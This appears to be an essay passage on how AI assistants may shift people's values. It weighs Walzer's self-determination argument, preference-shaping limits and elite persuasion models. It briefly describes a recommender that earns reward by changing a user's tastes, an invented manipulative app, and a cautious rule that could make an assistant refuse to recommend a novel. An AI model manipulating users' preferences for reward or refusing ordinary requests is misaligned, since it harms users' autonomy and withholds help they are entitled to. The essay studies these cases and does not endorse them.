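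People pick up biases from AI on simple tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed participants sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad. The participants then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. But these were quick judgments about ambiguous pictures, where it can be reasonable to defer to a second opinion, whereas few people would give up their religion because an AI disagreed with it.

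### Less variety

AI systems might make people more alike even if they persuaded nobody of anything in particular. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western way. They also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, presumably because they were closer to what the Americans had wanted to write.

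Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) review a growing literature on this subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They cite work by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani and by Wenger and Kenett as evidence that AI-generated text is making expression more uniform in various fields. They also report that Hao and colleagues, and Qian and Wang, find signs that scientists who adopt AI complete established lines of work faster but explore a narrower range of questions.

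These findings are about what people write and study. An Indian student who accepts an American-sounding sentence about a festival may still celebrate the festival exactly as her parents do. But people pass on a practice partly by describing it, so a change in how they describe it could eventually affect what the next generation cares about, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't test.

### From individuals to a population

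These experiments compare people who had a certain conversation with people who didn't. That is a good way to measure the effect of the conversation, but none of the experiments shows that AI has changed the values of a whole population. To estimate the effect on a country, we would also need to know how many people have such conversations, how often, and whether different systems shift people's values in the same direction.

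The effects may well be smaller outside the laboratory. Researchers pay participants to discuss politics for 15 minutes, which many people would never choose to do. Rival campaigns can use the same systems, and their effects might partly cancel out. AI conversations may also replace other sources that would have influenced people just as much. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2026), for example, talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

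Small influences could still matter a great deal if they all went in one direction. Guilbeault and colleagues warn of "cultural drift", in which repeated contact with AI slowly changes what a population thinks without anyone recognising the cause. They also cite experiments suggesting that a committed minority of about a quarter of a group, or less, can sometimes shift the rest to a new norm, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. If so, an AI that won over a minority might indirectly change everyone else. But their warning about drift draws on studies of individuals, including the one about happy and sad faces, so drift across a population is still a hypothesis.

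To test how far AI changes people's values, researchers could survey the same people for many years and compare heavy users of AI with similar people who rarely use it. But the heavy users might have differed from the start in ways the survey missed. A better test would be possible if a chatbot became available in some regions well before others, for reasons unrelated to the values of people there. Either study would need honest survey answers, which are becoming harder to get. Guilbeault and colleagues report that AI-generated respondents now often pass the standard checks that survey companies use to confirm that respondents are real people.

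## Does the dispute bear on AI persuasion and preference shaping?

No published work seems to apply Walzer's chemical example to AI. Using it to judge chatbots extends his argument, and he might not accept the extension. The nearest discussion is probably Cibralic's *Influence, War, and Ethics* (2023), which brings Walzer's idea of self-determination into a debate about Russian social media posts during the 2016 American election.

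Whether the extension works depends on how closely an AI assistant resembles the chemical in the features that made using the chemical wrong. The three accounts differ on what those features are.

### How an assistant differs from the chemical

Imagine that Samir starts using an assistant from a Swedish company. He asks it to write to his suppliers, and when the shop is quiet he talks to it about the news, his children and whether shops should close on Fridays.

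The chemical would change Samir's values without giving him anything to think about, whereas the assistant gives him sentences he can weigh. AI seems to persuade largely through factual claims, so anyone who objected to the chemical because it bypassed Samir's reason has much less to object to here. They can still object that some of the claims are false and some of the influence goes unnoticed. An assistant could also mislead Samir using only truths, by giving him every good reason to open on Fridays and none to close. On the group and membership accounts, it matters less whether the influence bypasses reason, because the wrong is that outsiders decide what Algerians value, by whatever means.

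Samir installed the assistant himself, whereas nobody asked the Algerians about the water. But he agreed only to get help with his letters. If you hire a tutor to teach your son algebra, you haven't agreed to let the tutor change his religion. A clear warning would solve this problem for Samir, who could then accept or refuse the influence. However, if Algerians hold a right jointly, Samir can't waive it for his neighbours by consenting.

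Samir can also answer back. Monti, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, thinks the influence in such exchanges is not reciprocal, because chatbots affect what their users decide but are not communicative agents. If Samir wins an argument with the baker, the baker may change his mind and repeat Samir's point to the next customer, whereas the assistant may concede politely and then make its original argument to Leila an hour later. Samir's replies protect him, which matters most on the rational agency account, but they hardly affect what the rest of the country hears.

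Monti also considers how chatbots bring evaluative language into a community and so affect the words its members have for understanding themselves. This concern is closer to the membership account. If the assistants people use all call Friday closing "lost trading hours", the phrase may spread to people who have never used an assistant.

Unlike the chemical, which came from a single government with a specific aim, AI influence usually has several sources and is often unintended. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, was checking a chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory language and came to believe that it was sentient, although nobody had designed it to convince him.

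An assistant can also acquire a political or cultural lean by accident. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers train models on the preferences of a few thousand people and release them to billions. If 60 per cent of those few thousand like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She also reports that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one.

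The lack of intention weakens the analogy most for the membership account, as the example of the shoe factory near Anka's village suggested. But a company that measures the drift in its users' values and does nothing about it has at least decided to let it continue. The analogy is also weaker when there are several assistants, since rivals may shift people's values in different directions, though this matters less if all the developers learn from similar people.

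The chemical works overnight and perhaps permanently, whereas most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. Slow, reversible change gives people time to notice it, argue about it and decide what to teach their children, so this difference also weakens the analogy for the membership account. It is also harder to claim that Samir can't shed his values, as Mele would claim in the case of the chemical.

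But slow change is easy to miss, and institutions may respond even more slowly. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) observe in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and customs take weeks, months or years to adjust. Some effects also remain after their cause is removed. If Algerians close their religious schools during a decade of using the assistant, deleting it won't bring the teachers back.

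Finally, the company is Swedish, and Algerians have no vote on how it designs its product. This is irrelevant on the rational agency account, because an Algerian company could bypass Samir's reason just as easily. On the other two accounts, foreign control is most of the remaining case against the assistant.

### An honest assistant and a manipulative app

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how close someone's values are to Swedish social democracy, and the average Algerian adult is at 30. Sixty per cent of adults use the Swedish assistant. It gives them only true and relevant reasons, yet they move up the scale by 2 points a year. If this continues at the same rate for ten years and non-users stay at 30, the users will have moved 20 points to 50, and the national average will have moved 12 points to (0.6 × 50) + (0.4 × 30) = 42.

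Neither assumption is realistic. The drift would probably slow once people had heard the main arguments, and non-users would pick up some of the new views from their friends. But the example shows that a modest average can hide large changes. If people's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 16 per cent of Algerians start above 50, about 36 per cent are above it after ten years, and a majority are after seventeen.

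The second case is an app that gives horoscopes and life advice to 1,000 users, each in a different town. It invents messages from admirers, makes users feel guilty about things they haven't done, and withholds comforting forecasts until they agree with it. Within a year it moves each user 20 points up the same scale. In a country with ten million adults, that raises the national average by 0.002 points.

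On the rational agency account, the app wrongs a thousand people and the assistant may wrong nobody. The assistant moves six million people as far as the app moves a thousand, so its total effect is 6,000 times as large, but on this account size alone doesn't make a change wrong. If the assistant gives the best reasons on every side and people still move, it has done what a good teacher does. If it gives reasons for only one side, the individualist has a complaint, though a milder one than against the app, because Samir can still ask the baker for the other side.

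The membership account reverses this order, making the assistant the greater concern. The app has damaged a thousand people's part in the common life, but Algerian religion and politics go on much as before. The assistant is changing what most Algerians care about, and they have never decided together to let it. This case resembles the ministry's grants to the village, except that the ministry wanted to end a way of life, while the Swedish company may only want subscribers.

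The group account also gives little reason to object to the app and more reason to object to the assistant. But the generals might claim the authority to waive Algeria's complaint by granting the company a licence.

### Is the honest assistant influence or external determination?

Walzer doesn't say where influence becomes determination, but several of his remarks suggest that the honest assistant is permissible. He says that politics needs "relatively self-enclosed arenas", and that perfect enclosure has probably never existed. He also thinks that even countries locked into markets they can't control can dramatically change their domestic life, because what happens in a country depends above all on its own politics. The same may be true of Algerians who use a Swedish assistant, since they still have their own mosques, families and quarrels.

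International law makes a similar distinction. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that one state may not intervene in another's choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system. But intervention generally has to be coercive to be unlawful. Cibralic reports that most of the experts who discussed social media election interference for the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, concluded that it was not coercive.

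The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argues that the Russian campaign of 2016 was also wrong because it undermined Americans' self-determination, since outsiders posing as Americans took part in a debate that belonged to Americans. If Americans had posted the same material, the corruption of the debate would have come from inside the political community, so no outsider's will would have displaced the people's own.

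Cibralic has three objections. Foreign posts succeed only if people in the target country choose to take them up and spread them, so their success is partly those people's own doing. Ideas cross borders so often that nobody can say when an opinion stops being foreign. And the Russians' deception was wrong because it was deception, and deception can also be troubling when one American pretends to be another.

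The last objection resembles the individualist's reply to Walzer, because both locate the wrong in how the speaker treats the audience. It seems right about the Russian posts. Her first objection is less convincing when applied to the assistant. A post spreads because people share it, often in public, where others can object. The assistant talks to each user alone, so six million people could change their values without sharing a single message. We then couldn't cite public debate as evidence that Algerians have made the new values their own.

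A better test is whether the Algerians could do something about the drift once they knew of it. Suppose the company publishes the figures every year, and Algerians argue about them. They might ask for a different assistant, build one themselves or decide they like the drift. The assistant would then be an influence, much like the Swedish broadcasters who argued openly for thirty years.

Suppose instead that the company hides the figures, or that Algerian hospitals and banks depend so heavily on the assistant that the country can't give it up, and Sweden refuses to let anyone alter it. The Swedes would then largely determine what Algerians come to value, even if everything the assistant said were true. The size of the shift doesn't settle the matter, because an open debate could move a nation by 40 points without outsiders determining the result.

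### Protecting the individual user

By 2024 writers on AI ethics commonly distinguished rational persuasion from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's weakness, as when an online casino works out from a customer's betting that he is addicted and offers him a free bet as he is about to leave the site. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems that exploit people in this way. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) describe the mechanisms by which generative AI persuades people and match them with ways to reduce the harm.

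These distinctions make it easy to condemn the horoscope app but are less help with the honest assistant, which uses only the kind of influence people usually find acceptable.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper about how chatbots may disempower the people who use them, gives criteria for when someone has inappropriately adopted an AI's values. The criteria exclude genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. The exclusion is sensible, but that feeling is weak evidence of moral learning, since the chemical would give Samir the same feeling. The user's reflection is better evidence, though a transcript may not show much of it.

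Gârbacea wants models to learn each user's own preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone. This would help stop the tastes of a few thousand people from spreading to billions. Samir's assistant might even help him defend Friday closing. She acknowledges that personalised models could trap people in their existing values or manipulate them, but thinks the limits can keep these risks manageable. However, if everyone talks to an assistant that shares their outlook, people may have less reason to talk to neighbours who don't. Personalisation could therefore protect individuals from having an average imposed on them while weakening the common life that matters on the membership account.

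Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will shape what people want. They hold that such influence is "neither bad nor avoidable", and point out that schools deliberately teach children fairness and public health campaigns try to change smokers' preferences. So they propose that designers stop treating preferences as fixed targets and limit how an AI system may change them. They suggest five limits:

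- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not look back at the end and wish things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: the system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
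- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when the system can't tell what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran also express most of these limits mathematically. For bounded influence, let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the preferences we expect someone to have at time *t* with the system and those we would expect under the baseline. The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*, and Δ(*t*) must never exceed a limit δ. If the baseline is that nothing changes, Δ for a user of the honest assistant is 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 20 after ten, so the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110.

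They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula applies it to the total accumulated gap. The difference matters for slow drift. The honest assistant never breaks a limit of 5 points of movement a year, but it breaks a limit of 5 points on the total gap in the third year.

The choice of baseline may matter even more. If Samir would have moved 1.5 points a year anyway from reading foreign newspapers, the assistant accounts for a gap of only 5 points after ten years. Kanwal and Tran don't settle on a baseline, but they suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor.

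Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as later approval. Kanwal and Tran judge a person's regret by the preferences they have at the end, so the chemical would easily pass this test, although it would fail any strict version of bounded influence. But they also say that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, and that preserving agency may then require intervention. Sweden's defenders could make the same argument about Algerian women. Kanwal and Tran want designers to make such judgments explicit, but Walzer would ask what right a designer in Stockholm has to make them for Algeria.

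All five limits apply to one person at a time. If six million people each move 20 points, each has moved as far as one user of the horoscope app. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the problem becomes harder when people's preferences influence one another, and leave that case for future work.

### Learning from people whom the system changes

AI systems often learn what people want from their choices and ratings, which the systems may already have influenced. If developers reward a recommendation system whenever Samir enjoys a video, it can earn the reward by finding videos he likes or by changing his tastes to suit the videos it already has.

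Kanwal and Tran discuss a formal model of this problem by Carroll and colleagues. A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, in which a fixed rule scores the results. In the *dynamic reward* version, the scoring rule represents the person's preferences, and the system's actions can change it. The designer then has to choose whether to score results by the preferences the person has before, during or after the interaction. Learning from people's demonstrations favours the preferences they had early on, training on their ratings favours the ones they have after the interaction, and a typical recommendation system favours whatever engages them now.

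Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which a system may follow a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Pettigrew would average the values of Samir's present and future selves, but this rule gives each self a veto. It would forbid the chemical, because his present self would object. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, but often little else does. An assistant that followed it strictly might refuse even to recommend a novel, in case it changed Samir in a way he would now dislike.

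### Protecting the public's say

Other proposals give more weight to the community. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a political community should debate and write the principles that guide its AI systems. Private companies often build for a global market, but a system guided by such principles could reflect the history and commitments of the people it serves. If Algerians had written the assistant's principles together, they would have little reason to object that Swedes had chosen them. But we would again have to ask who speaks for the community, because if the generals ran the consultation, Leila might get an assistant that told her to obey her husband.

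Trivedi and colleagues focus on how people, institutions and AI systems adapt to one another. They argue that an AI system can follow its instructions perfectly and still make things worse once everyone else responds to it, and that arrangements lose legitimacy when they bypass public deliberation. This fits the honest assistant well, since each conversation may be faultless and the problem appears only across the conversations of six million people. They recommend testing AI systems among others that adapt to them, and designing institutions along with the technology.

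An article by Knight-Hennessy Scholars at Stanford is mainly concerned with foreign influence. It claims that targeting the 80,000 swing voters who decided the 2016 American election would now cost less than $3,000, or under 4 cents each. Changing a voter's mind costs much more than reaching her. The article's proposals include evaluating foreign-made political technology before it is widely used, and international agreements against election manipulation. Such an evaluation might catch the Swedish assistant but not an identical one from a company in Algiers. That distinction is sensible on Walzer's view but arbitrary on the rational agency account.

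*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, questions whether AI should defer to communities at all. It opposes building majority values into AI when they conflict with accuracy, honesty, competence or lawfulness. One example is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs or services. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs this way. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe on duty was never justifiable. The paper treats these attitudes as rational responses to bad institutions, and argues that AI systems that adopted them would help keep those institutions in place.

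The figures on *wasta* are weak evidence of what people value, since someone can report that a practice is common while hating it. This may help the paper's case, because an assistant that refuses to help with *wasta* may be acting on values that many local people already hold. The refusal also leaves Samir free to think what he likes about bribery. It would be different if the developers treated his attachment to Friday closing as a flaw and designed the assistant to rid him of it.

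### When elites can choose what the public wants

A country's own rulers can use cheap persuasion too. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what they would do with it.

The simplest version has one ruling elite and two possible policies. In each period, chance determines which policy the elite wants, and it can carry out that policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift opinion first, and the cost rises increasingly steeply with the size of the shift. The elite may be selfish or benevolent, as long as it wants certain policies and doesn't know what it will want later.

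In Kunievsky's model, such an elite only ever moves opinion towards an even split, not towards unanimous support, because a divided public is easy to swing either way.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there are two periods, the elite values getting its preferred policy at 1 in each, and shifting a fraction *x* of the public costs 5*x*². The elite's preferred policy now has 90 per cent support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy in the second period. If it leaves opinion alone, it may later have to shift 40 per cent of the public at a cost of 5 × 0.4² = 0.8, so the expected cost is 0.4. If it lowers support to about 77 per cent now, that costs about 0.09, and the later shift would cost about 0.36, or 0.18 in expectation. The expected total is then about 0.27, so the elite does better by weakening a majority that currently agrees with it.

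If persuasion were five times as expensive, the elite would leave the 90 per cent majority alone. Reversing it later would cost 4 for a benefit of 1, and shrinking it now to a size worth reversing later would also cost too much. More generally, Kunievsky shows that a single elite moves the public towards an even split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

The result is less clear when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. A divided public is also easy for a rival to tip, so the elite in power may try to build so much support that reversing it wouldn't be worthwhile for the rival. At the expensive rate of 25*x*², 70 per cent support is enough, because shifting the 20 percentage points above an even split would cost the rival 1, which is all it stands to gain. At the cheap rate of 5*x*², the elite would need about 95 per cent. Below 4*x*², the rival would find it worthwhile to reverse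 even unanimous support. Cheaper persuasion can therefore make a society either more united or more divided, but when Kunievsky simulates a long rivalry with very cheap persuasion, opinion converges on an even split.

The model concerns support for policies, which can change while people's deeper values stay the same. It also assumes that elites can buy a shift of any size at a known price, but real campaigns often fail. Kunievsky doesn't specify the method of persuasion, which could be anything from honest information to propaganda, so an individualist would have to know which was used before objecting.

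A defender of self-determination has reason to worry about attempts to change a population's values, whatever the method. Walzer treats a regime's popular support as a reason for foreigners to leave it alone, but that support is much weaker evidence of self-determination if the regime can manufacture it. With a sufficiently persuasive assistant on every phone, the generals might not need deep roots in Algerian culture. They could make the people's values fit their government, which is much the same thing that Walzer forbids the Swedes to do, and then claim protection from foreign interference.
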